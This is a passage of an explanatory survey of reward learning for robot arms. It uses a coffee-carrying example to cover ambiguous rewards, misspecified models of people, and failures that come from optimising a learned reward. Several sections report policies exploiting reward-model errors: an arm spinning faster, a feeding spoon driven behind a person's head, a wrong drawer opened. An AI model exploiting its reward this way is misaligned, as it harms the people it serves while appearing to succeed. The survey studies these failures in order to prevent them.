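Some features of an environment, such as the physics of a kitchen, can't be changed, so Amin and Singh also consider a learner that must choose from a fixed set of environments. If it always picks the one expected to provide the most new information, its choices are nearly as good as the best possible selection. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses multiple tasks, and notes that having a person and a robot cooperate in a single environment is not enough to identify the reward.

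In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) extend this to several types of feedback and prove that even unlimited, error-free feedback from one environment can leave the weights ambiguous. The coffee example shows why. On the original table, any two paths that differ by three steps above the laptop also differ by three steps on the right. The robot can therefore add 6 to the laptop weight and subtract 6 from the right-side weight without changing any comparison, which turns the owner's weights into those for "keep left". With the laptop on the left, the straight path has three more steps above the laptop and the detour has three more on the right, so the same change to the weights reverses which path the robot prefers.

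Their method first chooses the layouts that can expose the most new constraints on the weights, then chooses demonstrations, comparisons, corrections or emergency stops within those layouts. They tested it in two simulated grid worlds, one with lava to avoid. Each world had 50 layouts, ten of which they held back. A program generated error-free feedback from the true reward function. For every type of feedback, the learned rewards gave zero regret on the held-back layouts in the plain grid and nearly zero in the lava grid. The same amount of randomly chosen feedback left some regret in both.

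The method's advantage seems to come mainly from choosing well, since the number of layouts differed little. With demonstrations in the plain grid, it used 4.3 layouts on average and random selection used 5.2. The best type of feedback depended on how much there was. In a small example with only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed the weights most, but with unlimited feedback comparisons did, because they can also rank two bad paths. In the lava grid, randomly chosen emergency stops worked better than randomly chosen comparisons, because the stops came just before the lava, while most pairs of paths hardly differed in how much lava they touched.

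This removes the ambiguity between features that happen to coincide in one place. But the teacher in these experiments knew the exact weights and how every training layout worked, and used them to calculate which layouts would help. A coffee owner can't do that, and may not even realise that the robot has confused her laptop with the right side of the table.

### Telling the robot what matters

But she could just tell the robot to stay away from the laptop. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses sentences like this to interpret demonstrations in a task very similar to the running example. A seven-jointed arm carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. From one curved path, the robot might infer that it should avoid the laptop, stay near the person, do both, or simply move in curves.

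The robot describes each state with 19 numbers, which give the position and orientation of its gripper and the positions of the person and the objects. A large language model reads the instruction and marks which numbers matter. For "Stay away from the laptop", a correct *mask* keeps the positions of the gripper and the laptop and marks the rest as irrelevant. During training, the method adds random noise to each irrelevant number and penalises the reward model if its output changes. The reward model learns to ignore, for example, where the person was standing. In the tests, deleting the irrelevant numbers instead did poorly with the language model's masks. Deletion is easier, but one wrong mark by the language model discards information for good.

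Hwang and colleagues first tested this in a simulator, with generated demonstrations and 242 possible preferences built from five features. An earlier approach that used the instruction but no mask needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well as their method. They measured success by how often the reward model picked the better of two paths, which isn't the same as low regret.

People often give incomplete instructions, such as "Stay away" without naming what to avoid. In these cases, a second language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and writes out what the person probably meant. Across six simple preferences, its output included the right meaning 76.4% of the time. A confident wrong guess could be worse than leaving the question open.

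The researchers also collected 1,200 demonstrations from two experts, who guided a physical arm by hand according to 50 assigned preferences. When the learned reward functions chose among recorded test paths, regret was 44.8% lower than for the approach without masks, and 59.4% lower when the researchers supplied perfect masks. This is better evidence than the simulation because human demonstrations are less tidy. It doesn't show how the method would work when ordinary users describe their own preferences, or when the arm plans new paths.

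The mask removes ambiguity caused by irrelevant parts of the scene. It can't by itself distinguish "avoid the laptop" from "keep left", because "keep left" depends only on the gripper's position, which the mask has to preserve. To tell the two apart, the robot still needs demonstrations with the laptop in different places, and the study did vary the arrangement of objects.

### Values or mistakes?

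Varying the scene and adding language both work on the assumption that people pursue their values reasonably well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a robot could learn without that assumption. They divide a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, including any biases. The robot sees only the behaviour. To make things as easy as possible, they suppose it already knows what the person would do in every situation. Three accounts of the coffee owner still fit perfectly:

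| Account of the owner | What she values | How she chooses | What a robot would do if it believed this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | One point for every action she in fact takes | Takes the action with the most reward | Copy her, mistakes included |
| Anti-rational | Minus one point for every action she in fact takes | Takes the action with the least reward | Anything except what she would do |
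| Creature of habit | Nothing | Does the same whatever the rewards are | Anything at all |

These accounts are contrived, but a sensible account raises the same problem. If we reverse both the owner's real weights and her real way of choosing, slips included, the new account predicts exactly the same behaviour. In the reversed account, she wants the coffee late, spilled and carried over the laptop, but she reliably does the opposite of what she wants. The Boltzmann formula has the same symmetry, because β = −1 with rewards of 2 and 5 gives the same probabilities as β = 1 with rewards of −2 and −5. Researchers keep robots from drawing the reversed conclusion by deciding that β is positive before any data come in. Moving the laptop wouldn't show which account is right, since both also predict the same behaviour in the new layout.

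Choosing the simplest account that fits the behaviour favours the wrong accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying the account's planner to its reward function must reproduce the owner's behaviour, so no account can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The three accounts in the table come close to this minimum, because each needs only a few more lines, such as "give one point for whatever she does". A sensible account needs a longer program because it must also record which of her actions were mistakes and how bad they were, information that the behaviour alone doesn't contain.

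The last step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that people disagree about what counts as rational and even contradict their own earlier judgements. The point about the reversed account is more secure, because reversing a sensible account takes only two minus signs, so the two are almost equally simple in any reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider counting the program's running time, or requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, but they find ways around both.

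A poker game illustrates the problem. Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm him by losing, and his confidence has persuaded her that his hand is better. The two reward functions are exact opposites, yet both explain the call. Reading the steps of her reasoning could show which one is right, but only to someone who already knew what each step referred to.

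In the worst case, this should worry someone who builds robot arms a great deal. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that any policy has at least half the largest possible regret under some reward function. But that reward function might be implausible, such as one that rewards spilling coffee into the keyboard. When a person pushes an arm away from a laptop, it is safe to assume that they aren't trying to bring it closer. It is less safe to assume that people's actions reflect their aims when they repeatedly make subtler mistakes, because the robot could take those for preferences.

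Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that learning values is hopeless. People routinely judge what others want and when they are irrational, and these judgements often agree, so people must share some assumptions that go beyond simplicity. A robot needs such *normative assumptions* too, and it can't get them from observing behaviour alone. Different assumptions can lead to very different conclusions from the same behaviour. In an example by Steinhardt and Evans, a woman puts off a task until the last of nine days. After six days, a learner that assumes she is rational apart from random errors is very confident that she doesn't care about the task, while a learner that allows for procrastination never becomes confident of that.

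## What happens when the robot's assumptions about the person are wrong?

To learn from the coffee owner, the robot must assume that its features cover everything she cares about, that it knows how her choices follow from her values, and that it knows which options she had. Any of these assumptions can be wrong, an error called *misspecification*. The owner may want the cup kept away from her clothes, while the robot measures only time, tilt and the laptop. She may choose short-sightedly, while the robot expects only random mistakes. Or she may have guided the arm over the laptop because a cable blocked the detour, which the robot didn't know.

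The robot's assumptions about what a person knew matter as much as its assumptions about what she could do. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café without knowing it has closed. If the robot assumes she knew, it will conclude that she wanted something else, such as a walk.

### Growing confident in a wrong answer

Bayesian inference only compares the reward functions on the robot's list. If they all explain the evidence badly, the least bad one still ends up with nearly all the probability.

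Suppose the owner is sitting at the table and wants the cup kept away from her. She guides the arm along a wide path that stays clear of her but crosses a corner of the laptop. The robot has only the two hypotheses from the earlier example, that she wants to protect the laptop or that she is indifferent to it. Under these hypotheses, respectively, the straight path had rewards of −5 and −1, and the detour had rewards of −2 and −3. Suppose the wide path has rewards of −6 and −4, the lowest of the three paths under both hypotheses. At β = 1, the probability that the owner would take the wide path is 0.017 if she wants to protect the laptop and 0.042 if she is indifferent to it.

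Both hypotheses give what she did a low probability, but it is about two and a half times as likely under "indifferent". After five such demonstrations, the robot is 99% sure that she doesn't care about the laptop, even though she may care about it a great deal, just less than she cares about her clothes.

### Letting the robot doubt all its hypotheses

Bobu and colleagues deal with this by having the robot learn β along with the weights, instead of fixing it in advance. The robot keeps a joint belief over both and updates it after each path ξ:

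P(w, β | ξ) ∝ P(ξ | w, β) P(w, β)

Suppose the robot in the example also considers β = 0, where the owner picks each of the three paths with probability one third, whatever her values. One third is much higher than 0.042, so random choice is now the best explanation of the wide path.

| | After one wide path | After five |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "indifferent", with β fixed at 1 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
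| Probability of "indifferent", with β either 0 or 1 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Probability that β is 0 | 0.92 | Over 0.99 |

The second robot draws no conclusion about the laptop, which is reasonable because the laptop wasn't the reason for the wide paths. The owner's behaviour looks random to the robot only because it has no feature for her distance from the cup. Bobu and colleagues therefore interpret β as the robot's *situational confidence*, meaning how well its hypotheses can explain what the person is doing. A high β for some set of weights means that those weights explain her behaviour, while a low β for every set suggests that the robot's hypotheses don't include the right one.

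The right response to a low β depends on the task. The robot could stop and ask for clarification, ignore the input and carry on, or plan with its full joint belief, so that a demonstration it can't explain hardly changes its path.

### Four tests with demonstrations

Bobu and colleagues had twelve people guide a physical seven-jointed arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficient motion, distance from the table and closeness to the laptop. After the demonstrations, it did the calculations using 19 combinations of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100.

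The method worked well when people had to avoid the laptop. Ten of the twelve demonstrations gave a high β for the correct weights. With one good demonstration, the peak was at β = 100. With all twelve, it was at about 1, because two people had come too close to the laptop. When people had to keep the cup away from their bodies, a feature the robot lacked, the method gave every combination of weights a low β, as intended.

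The other two tests showed where the method can fail. When the person started in a different position, some demonstrations that kept the cup away from the person also kept it away from the laptop. From one of these, the robot confidently inferred that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Other people took a short path past the laptop. Adding their demonstrations made the robot less confident, but it still inferred that protecting the laptop was the more likely goal.

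In the last test, people had to keep the cup close to the table, which the robot did have a feature for. The feature added up the distance at every point of the path, so the best path dropped straight to the table and stayed there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration looked like a poor attempt, and the robot needed all twelve to identify the right weights clearly. β can therefore be low because the designer defined a feature differently from how people understand it.

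### When to ignore a push

A robot that learns from pushes has no time to update a full joint belief, so Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut. After a push, the robot works out the smallest push that would have changed its features by the same amount. If the person pushed the arm straight down and the cup came closer to the table, the real push and the smallest one are nearly the same, and the estimated β is high. If they pushed mostly sideways and the cup happened to drop a little, a much smaller push would have done the job, and the estimate is low:

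β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the actual push, u* is the smallest equivalent push, k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the assumed cost of effort. The robot converts β̂ into a probability p that its features can explain the push. To do this, it needs earlier examples of pushes for which the researchers knew the answer. It then multiplies the usual change in weights by p:

w_new = w_old + α p (Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

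With p = 1, this is Losey and colleagues' rule. With p = 0.1, the push that moved the laptop weight from −1 to −2 in the earlier example would move it only to −1.1.

To get those examples, Bobu and colleagues recorded single pushes from another twelve people. Estimated β was significantly higher when the robot had the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). Pushes about a missing feature still changed the features the robot did have, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned something false.

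Twelve more people then corrected the arm while it was learning, in four tasks. The robot lacked the relevant feature in two of them. For example, people had to turn the cup upright when the robot had no feature for the cup's angle. The researchers assigned the correct motion and measured regret as the difference in feature totals between that motion and the arm's actual motion. When the feature was missing, estimating β gave lower regret than the usual fixed β (p = 0.001), and the weights fluctuated less (p = 0.0025). When the robot had the feature, neither measure differed significantly.

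Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense because ignoring a push meant to correct the cup's angle stops the robot from learning something false about the table but doesn't turn the cup upright.

Adding more features worsens one limit of the method. With many features, some combination of weights will probably fit any single demonstration fairly well, and the robot will mistake whatever doesn't fit for noise. Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem that only a larger and more varied set of inputs can reduce. Their own tests used only a few features. They also note that a low β could mean either that the robot lacks a feature or that its model of how people choose is wrong.

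### Learning the missing feature

Once the robot detects that it can't explain the owner's behaviour, it could ask her what it is missing. *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input* (Bobu, 2020) suggests this as future work, along with switching to a richer set of hypotheses whenever β is low for all the current ones. The richer set would need more data and computation, so it makes sense to use it only when the simpler one fails.

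One way to teach the robot a new feature is with a trace. For example, the owner could move the cup from right in front of her to a distance she is comfortable with. Every later moment in the trace should score better than every earlier one, so ten moments give 45 comparisons. Unlike a full demonstration, the trace doesn't involve trade-offs with time and tilt. It can still be ambiguous, since moving the cup away from her may also move it towards the window. Ngui and colleagues tested traces only with generated data.

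The robot can then check whether the new feature explains the behaviour it could not explain before. Suppose that, with the new feature, a third hypothesis gives the wide path a reward of −1 and the other two paths −5. At β = 1, the person would choose the wide path each time with probability 0.96 under this hypothesis, compared with one third under random choice. If the robot's estimate of β stayed low, it would have reason to think that it had learned the wrong feature or that something else was missing.

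### Options the person never had

A robot can have all the right features and still misjudge what a person wants if it assumes she rejected an option she never had. Suppose a cable blocks the detour around the laptop, so the owner can only carry the cup straight across the laptop or along its whole length. She goes straight across to keep the crossing short. The robot doesn't know about the cable, so it assumes she could have taken the detour. At β = 1, its probability that she wants to protect the laptop falls from 0.5 to 0.05, even though she chose that path to protect the laptop.

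*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person was choosing from. In one example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she never noticed the cheaper bag beside them. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging and paying more.

The experiments tested different versions of the error with simulated people who gave demonstrations in four grid worlds with lava. The table below shows the robot's regret relative to a robot that saw the same demonstration but knew the person's real options. A negative number means the error helped.

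| Could the person choose the best option? | The robot's list of her options | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves some out | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds some she lacked | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No, but the robot thinks she could | Adds some she lacked | 0.228 |
| No, but the robot thinks she could | Does both | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the error often made no difference to the robot's path. The high mean in the last row comes from a few extreme cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7. In that row, the person's choice can be the worst option on the robot's list, as in the cable example, and the robot then learns the opposite of what she wants.

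The first two rows cancel out because they are symmetric. If the person would choose the same thing from either list, swapping her real options with the robot's list turns a harmful mistake into an equally helpful one. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is zero when both versions of the mistake are equally likely. They suggest giving the robot a long list of options, since this makes the last row less likely. But a longer list also makes mistakes harder to detect, because the person is less likely to reveal one by doing something that isn't on the list.

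Most of these lists were random, whereas real people overlook options for particular reasons. In a more realistic test, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed she had also considered stopping short to avoid the lava. This gave a regret of 0.666. The tests don't show how often the options people actually consider differ from a robot's list in these ways.

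### Is she teaching or just doing the task?

A person who knows that the robot is learning may choose actions to teach it. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call such a person *pedagogic* and someone who simply does the task *literal*. Suppose a robot sees a person walking along a pavement beside some grass, and at first thinks it equally likely that walking on the grass is allowed or forbidden. If it is allowed, a literal person takes each route half the time, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Seeing the person on the pavement therefore raises the robot's probability that the grass is forbidden from 0.5 to 0.67 if it assumes she is literal, and to 1 if it assumes she is pedagogic. If she is in fact literal, a robot that assumes she is pedagogic becomes certain that the grass is forbidden, when the probability should be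 only 0.67.

Milli and Dragan prove that this mistake is at least as costly as the reverse one. Let U(H, R) be how well a human H and a robot R do together, with 0 for literal and 1 for pedagogic:

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first and last steps hold because each robot is the best possible partner for the human it assumes. The middle step holds because, by definition, a pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human does. So a literal robot is the safer choice when nobody knows whether the person will be literal or pedagogic.

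Experimental data suggest even stronger reasons to prefer the literal robot. Milli and Dragan used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 online participants moved through a grid world, some of them knowing that a learner would watch. The literal robot inferred the reward function slightly more accurately than the pedagogic robot even from participants who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that only 70% of those participants fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one. In simulation, a similar mixture reduced the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90% and hardly affected the literal robot's. At 90%, the pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan didn't identify.

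Using a model that predicts people better doesn't always improve inference. Milli and Dragan prove this with nine made-up observations, retold here with coffee. Six demonstrations come from owners who want to protect the laptop, and they take two narrow detours and four wide ones. The other three come from indifferent owners, who take two straight paths and one narrow detour. Both models describe indifferent owners correctly. Model A also correctly assigns protective owners a one-third probability of taking the narrow detour, while model B assigns them two thirds. Model A gives the nine demonstrations four times the probability that model B does.

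But only the narrow detours are ambiguous, and B does better on those. Starting from even odds, A gives each narrow detour a one-half probability of coming from a protective owner, while B gives it two thirds. Two of the three did come from protective owners. A predicts behavior better because it has a more accurate rate for how often protective owners take the wide detour, but a wide detour identifies the kind of owner under either model.

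### How much does a small error matter?

People's biases seem to do less harm than a robot's ignorance of them. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with various biases and compared a robot that knew the bias with one that always assumed the Boltzmann model. The wrong assumption did far more damage than the differences between biases. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because she can't see the distant one. A robot that assumes she can see both concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good or better.

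A robot will never have a perfect model of a person, and even a nearly correct model can lead it to learn badly wrong values. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves this for demonstrations with continuous actions. For any set of such demonstrations, it is possible to construct a person whose behaviour is as close as we like to the robot's model, yet from whom the robot learns reward parameters with a squared error more than half the largest possible. The proof changes the person's probabilities only around the exact actions that the robot observed. Real people's biases are unlikely to line up with a robot's data in this way.

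Under a further assumption, the error is limited:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[D(π*, π̃)]

The left side is the expected squared distance between the learned reward parameters θ̃ and the true ones θ*. D measures how much the person's real choice probabilities π* differ from the assumed ones π̃, averaged over the situations she encounters. Halving D halves the limit on the error. The constant c measures how sharply her behaviour depends on the parameters. The assumption is roughly that if raising a parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues expect this to hold for many natural biases, but they found a simple navigation task where it fails.

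They then tested the prediction with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a robot that assumed near-perfect play misjudged where they were trying to land. The researchers gradually changed the robot's model of the player to imitate the real players more closely. As they did, the robot's estimate of the landing spot improved, and there was no sign that a small remaining error in the model caused a large mistake in the estimate. This is encouraging, but the robot had to learn only one number, the position of the pad.

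Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate (2022) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They count a learned reward function as correct if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. They show that a robot can learn a correct reward function from a person's behaviour only if its model of her would produce the same behaviour from a reward function that ranks policies in the same order as her true one. A wrong β meets this condition when the robot is free to choose the scale of the rewards, because the error then changes only their size. But the robot can learn the wrong ranking if the person has a bias whose effect on her behaviour can't be matched by rescaling the reward or changing it in another way that preserves the ranking.

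That test treats tiny errors and huge ones alike, so *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces it with a distance between reward functions, which is zero when two reward functions rank policies identically. The analysis suggests that very mild errors in the model of the person can lead to very large errors in the learned reward function.

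Part of the disagreement comes from how the two groups measure error. Suppose the reward has a single feature with a true weight of +0.01, and the robot learns −0.01. The squared distance that Hong and colleagues use is only 0.0004, but the robot ranks all policies in reverse, so Skalse and Abate's distance is 1, the largest possible. The second measure is more informative if the robot will optimise what it learned, because the sign of the weight determines which way the arm moves. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. However, Skalse and Abate's own results describe possible failures, while the Lunar Lander players are evidence about which failures occur with real people, at least in one small game.

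Even where Hong and colleagues' limit applies, a better model of the person may not help the robot infer the reward. Improving the model lowers the maximum possible error, but the actual error can still rise. In Milli and Dragan's data, the pedagogic model was better than the literal model at predicting people who were teaching, yet the robot that used it was no better at inferring the reward.

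## Why can a model that predicts preferences well still lead to bad behaviour?

A robot that understands how its owner chooses and has thousands of accurate answers from her can still go wrong when it acts on what it has learned. Suppose the coffee robot has 1,000 possible paths, all equally common in its training data. Its value model predicts the reward exactly for 999 of them, the best of which is worth 9. The last path tips the coffee into the keyboard and is worth −10, but the model rates it +10. The model's average error is only 0.001 × 20 = 0.02, but a robot that takes the path with the highest rating will spill the coffee every time, with a regret of 19.

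A test of the model's predictions would probably miss the problem. If a tester picks two paths at random, the pair includes the bad path only about 0.2% of the time, so the model ranks at least 99.8% of pairs correctly. A test set of 60 random paths would leave out the bad path 94% of the time.

The harm depends on how hard the robot searches for a high rating. If it draws one path at random and follows it, it spills the coffee 0.1% of the time. If it draws 100 paths and follows the one with the highest rating, it spills the coffee about 10% of the time, and with 5,000 draws this rises to over 99%. Searching for high ratings also finds the paths that the model overrates, however rare they were in the data. This is a form of distribution shift, but unlike in the moved laptop example, the robot causes the shift by optimising.

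### Three simulated tasks

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found that ordinary training produces this kind of failure. They worked only in simulators and used generated preferences. In one task, a two-jointed arm reaches for a target. In the other two, an assistive arm feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on the person's arm. The researchers treated each simulator's built-in reward function as the true one.

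The researchers first trained an expert policy on the true reward, then replaced varying fractions of its actions, from none to all, with random ones. This gave 324 trajectories of varying quality, which make 52,326 pairs, and they used the true reward to label the better trajectory in each pair. A small neural network learned a reward from these labels using the Bradley-Terry formula. They tested it on 1,770 pairs made from 60 new trajectories, then trained a policy to maximise the learned reward.

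| | Reaching | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test pairs the model ranked correctly | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success rate after training on the learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success rate after training on the true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |
| Learned reward of the policy trained on it | 45 | 277 | 17 |
| Learned reward of the policy trained on the true reward | 3 | 124 | 10 |

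The last two rows show that the reward model was at fault, because it scored the policy that failed higher than the one that succeeded. If the only problem had been that training had not found a good policy, the reward model would still have scored the successful policy higher.

The 52,326 preferences are also less varied than you might expect, because they all compare the same 324 trajectories. The test trajectories came from the same mixture of expert and random actions, so testing on them couldn't show how the model would rate very different trajectories. In the feeding task, more data raised success from 6% with 780 preferences to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with the full set. In the scratching task, success never got above about 1%.

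### What the reward models had learned

In the feeding task, the reward should depend on the distance between the spoon and the mouth. Let x be the spoon's position in centimetres along a line through the mouth, negative in front of the face and positive towards the back of the head. The correct rule is −|x|, which is highest at the mouth. In front of the face, the simpler rule x gives the same values, such as −20 at 20 centimetres from the mouth. The two rules differ only past the mouth, where few of the training trajectories went. At 10 centimetres past the mouth, the correct rule gives −10 and the simpler one gives +10. The network had learned something close to the simpler rule, so the robot tried to move the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

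The reaching arm folded up and spun. The true reward doesn't depend on the arm's speed, but in the training data, faster movement was correlated with slightly higher reward, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. This weight made little difference at the speeds in the data, but a policy can keep increasing the predicted reward by spinning the arm faster.

These are *spurious correlations*, patterns that hold in the training data but don't reflect what makes behaviour good. Unlike the "keep left" data, the reaching data contained some evidence against the wrong explanation, but too little to stop the network from using it.

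Tien and colleagues then looked for what makes the problem worse. Removing inputs that do not affect the true reward, such as joint speeds, greatly improved reaching, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number of these *distractor features* left in. Removing them did not help with feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the robot needs.

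Hiding an input that matters did more damage. When the reward model could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it, and success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time, even though it could not observe the food either. The failure therefore came from the reward model, which could not learn from preferences that the food mattered. The 97.3% is much higher than the 60% in the main experiment, so results for feeding depend a lot on the set-up.

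Boltzmann errors in the answers also greatly worsened the resulting policy, even though they affected fewer than 3% of the answers and accuracy on test pairs was at least as high as with perfect answers. Such errors can help a robot that has unlimited data, but here the data were finite.

A learned reward can be close to the true one on the training data but further from it on the states the robot reaches while optimising. One comparison used two feeding models, one trained on perfect answers and the other on answers with errors. On the training data, the model trained with errors was closer to the true reward, with a distance of 0.136 against 0.165. On the states the robot reached while optimising, it was further away, at 0.164 against 0.130, so choosing between the models by their distance on the training data would have picked the worse one.

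Scratching was the hardest task to fix. The tool has to touch the itch, keep moving and not press too hard, so whether any one input is good depends on the others. More data, a larger network, perfect answers and the removal of distractors all failed. Success improved a great deal only when the researchers gave the model an extra input indicating whether a scratch had just happened. In contrast, a simulated running robot's true reward depends almost entirely on its forward speed, and its reward model was roughly correct once it had enough data. Preferences seem to work much better when the true reward is simple in terms of the model's inputs.

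### What a low average error guarantees

The experiments don't show whether a more accurate model would have prevented the failures. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a low enough average error guarantees low regret, but that no fixed level of error is low enough for every realistic data set.

Their setting is a task with a list of states and actions, a true reward R and a learned reward R̂. The training data follow a distribution D, where D(s, a) is the share of the data in which the robot takes action a in state s. The model's average error on these data is at most ε, measured as a fraction of the range of true rewards:

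E_D[ |R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)| ] / range(R) ≤ ε

The robot then follows the best policy for the learned reward model R̂. Regret runs from 0 for the best policy under the true reward to 1 for the worst. A data distribution is *safe* if every reward model with an error of at most ε leads to a regret below some limit L. A single reward model that meets the error bound but leads to a regret of L or more makes the distribution unsafe, however unlikely the robot is to learn it.

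If the data include every action in every state, however rarely, some level of error is low enough to make them safe. Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper gives a sufficient condition:

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 · range(J)/range(R) · min D(s, a) · L

Here γ is the discount factor and range(J) is the difference in total reward between the best and worst policies. The important term is min D(s, a), the share of the data that covers the rarest action. The coffee robot example shows why, because each of its 1,000 paths makes up 0.001 of the data. For the worst path to get the highest rating, the model's errors on that path and the best path must add up to at least 19. This requires an average error of at least 0.019, slightly below the model's error of 0.02.

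A realistic robot can't achieve the required accuracy. Suppose there are a million combinations of state and action, the data cover them equally, and regret must stay below 0.1. Even in the most favourable case, the formula requires an average error below 0.00000007 of the reward range. A better proof couldn't relax this requirement much, because Fluri and colleagues also show that the formula is within a factor of √2 of the true limit.

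The second result concerns which data are unsafe when ε is fixed in advance. If everything a high-regret policy does makes up less than a fraction ε of the data, a reward model can give those actions the highest possible reward and match the true reward everywhere else. The bad policy is then optimal under the model, so the robot follows it. The model still passes the accuracy test because it is wrong on less than a fraction ε of the data and no single error can exceed the full range of rewards, which keeps the average error below ε.

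Collecting more data of the same sort doesn't help, because it doesn't increase the share that covers the bad behaviour. Sometimes no distribution is safe, because there are too many ways to behave badly, as with a robot arm that could spill coffee. If ε is 0.02 and there are 50 bad policies with no state-action pair in common, at least one of them must get 2% of the data or less.

A common precaution is *regularisation*, which penalises the new policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually the one the robot had before. If the model's error is low enough, the new policy has less regret than the reference policy, unless the reference was already the best choice under the true reward and the penalty. But for any fixed error and penalty strength, some data still allow high regret. For this to happen, the model has to overrate the bad actions by enough to outweigh the penalty, so those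 actions must be even rarer in the data than without the penalty.

These results describe what could happen in the worst case. Lukas Fluri points out that neural networks often do much better than that, and he leaves open how many real failures have this cause. For policies without regularisation, the paper also gives an exact test of whether data are safe, but using it requires the true reward function, which the robot is trying to learn. An engineer therefore can't use the theorems to predict whether a particular robot will fail. But they show that a good average score can't rule out failure, and the simulated feeding robot failed without anyone constructing a bad reward model for it.

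The same thing can happen on a physical robot, even while its success rate goes up. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a general-purpose reward model that scores video to train policies in a simulator to open a particular drawer. It tested the policies on a physical arm, in 120 trials before training and 120 after. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5%, but the arm opened the wrong drawer more often too, with the rate rising from 8.3% to 24.2%. The reward model scored this mistake well above most other failures, so training made it more common.

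### Fresh feedback and better coverage

Optimisation can take a robot outside its training data, and penalising it for this does not always help. Tien and colleagues trained a second network to recognise behaviour that differed from the training data, and subtracted a penalty for such behaviour from the reward. The penalty made performance worse, apparently because the policy learned to exploit errors in the penalty as well as in the reward.

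Another option is to let the robot act in situations its data doesn't cover, then ask for feedback on what it does. This should work immediately in the coffee example, because the robot would first tip coffee into the keyboard and its owner would correct the rating. Tien and colleagues tested the idea over 50 rounds. In each round, they took ten trajectories from the latest policy, generated correct preferences comparing them with each other and with earlier trajectories, and trained the reward model and the policy further. At the end, the model still had a very low test error and the policy still performed poorly. One possible explanation is that each round corrects the errors the current policy has found, and the next policy finds others. They describe the test as preliminary, and more trajectories per round or longer retraining might have worked better.

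A third approach is to choose the comparisons more carefully. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) presents six small grid worlds with spurious correlations. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as the agent moves and becomes still when it stops. Since good trajectories end with the agent stopping at the goal, a reward model can learn to reward still water, and the agent can then earn reward by stopping anywhere.

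One method keeps a ranked list of trajectories. It picks the unranked trajectory whose position in the list would give the most information about the reward model, then asks for comparisons until it can place that trajectory. A trajectory that beats the fifth on the list must also beat everything below the fifth, so a few answers produce many preferences. With the same number of questions, the average true reward in a world with lava rose from 8.70 under standard preference learning to 17.65. It hardly changed in a door-finding task (1.58 against 1.67) or a key-fetching task (10.60 against 11.52).

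The gains came mainly because the model learned the wrong goal altogether in fewer runs. There were only five runs per task, and Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. Choosing individual comparisons by information gain, as in Bıyık and colleagues' work, was often no better than the standard method. All of these methods choose from trajectories already recorded. If no recorded trajectory goes behind the person's head, no choice of comparisons will reveal that the feeding robot shouldn't go there. *Position* (2026) therefore argues that robots' reward models need data on bad behaviour.

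### Asking for reasons

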